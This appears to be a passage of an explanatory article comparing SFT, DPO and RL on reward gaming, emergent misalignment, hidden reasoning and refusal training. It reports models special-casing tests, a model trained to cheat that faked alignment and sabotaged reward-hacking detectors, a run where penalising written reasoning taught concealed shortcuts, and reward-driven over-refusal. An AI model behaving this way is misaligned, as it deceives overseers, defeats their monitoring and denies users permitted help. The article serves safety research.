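The same covariance rule explains reward gaming. A program that special-cases the test inputs passes the tests just as a correct program does, so both earn a reward of 1. Suppose a model solves a task properly in 20% of attempts, games the tests in 1% and fails in the rest. RL with a very weak KL penalty removes the failures and keeps the 20 to 1 ratio of proper to gamed solutions, so about 5% of the final answers are gamed. Gaming grows more on harder tasks, where proper solutions are rarer. If the model solves a task properly in only 0.1% of attempts and still games the tests in 1%, then 91% of the final answers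 are gamed.

RL can teach a model to cheat even if the model had no visible habit of cheating when training began. If one answer in a group of eight passes by gaming the tests and the other seven fail, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a real solution. Over thousands of steps, RL samples a huge number of answers and reinforces any exploit among them.

SFT on a fixed dataset does not search for ways to exploit the reward, but it copies any exploits in its examples. Rejection sampling can introduce them, because a faulty test lets gamed answers into the SFT data. In the Gemini comparison, one task asked the model to speed up a program measured by a timing script, and the SFT-only models cheated about as often as the production ones. RL can create reward gaming, but a model may already do it before RL begins. Offline DPO can learn a judge's biases, such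 as a preference for longer answers, but it cannot discover new ways to exploit them during training.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers used synthetic documents or prompts to tell a pretrained model how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on real Anthropic training tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

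The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time, although none of the training tasks had rewarded sabotage.

The researchers then applied ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-style prompts. The model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This fits the account that training acts on particular prefixes. Chat prompts seldom lead to the situations an agent reaches after several steps of reading files and running commands, so the model got little direct practice at behaving well in them. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better, as did preventing the cheating in the first place.

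As another remedy, the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It still learned to exploit them, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The training method and the reward were the same with and without this instruction, so RL did not automatically cause the misbehaviour to spread. The spread depended on whether the model had learned to cheat with permission or against its instructions. The experiment shows what can happen when a model knows the exploits and can use them, but does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary training.

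### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Developers can often see gaming in a model's reasoning, where it may write that it will special-case the tests. Penalising such statements can teach the model to hide its gaming. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon Responsibly and Safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

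For example, suppose an answer earns 1 for passing the tests and loses 0.5 if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Of eight passing answers, four take a shortcut and mention it, two take one without mentioning it, and two solve the task properly. The average reward is 0.75, so GRPO gives each answer that mentions a shortcut an advantage of −1 and each of the others +1. It therefore reinforces the unmentioned shortcuts as strongly as the real solutions.

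The penalty made the reasoning less useful for finding the remaining cheats. Google cites this case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It is safer to fix the test, or to penalise the shortcut itself where a check can detect it from the model's actions.

### Character and refusals

Character training shapes a model's personality, values and manner across all its answers. Lambert explains in *Crafting Model Character and Products* that it uses the ordinary post-training methods with more specific goals, and that little public research had explored it by mid-2026. Fine-tuning on text that shows a personality has proved more robust than describing the personality in a prompt, but this result does not show whether SFT, DPO or RL works best.

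Anthropic's approach, introduced with Claude 3, combines elements that a comparison of the three methods would need to separate. The model writes user messages about a trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they show the trait. The text and the preferences come from the model, while researchers choose the traits and check the effects. A fair test would hold the traits, prompts and answers fixed, then compare SFT on the top-ranked answers, DPO on the ranked pairs, and RL against the ranking model.

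For character, the best evidence comes from the studies of stances. SFT on a few hundred one-sided questions was enough to set a default, and DPO could shift a default when the responses in each preference pair differed in stance. Bhatia and colleagues' PPO runs changed stances least on those pairs, but they used a KL penalty meant to prevent large changes.

Controlled evidence on refusals is somewhat better. In the experiments described earlier, SFT taught refusals more consistently than DPO, and DPO on pairs of near-identical refusals weakened them. SFT is therefore the safer way to teach a model to refuse. DPO suits teaching it to distinguish between requests that sound alike, provided that each pair contrasts a refusal with an answer.

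Neither refusal experiment included RL on the model's own answers. RL has an obvious use where a model refuses in chat but complies after several steps as an agent, because RL can train on the prefixes that lead to compliance. The reward has to penalise unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, or a model can get the maximum reward by refusing everything.
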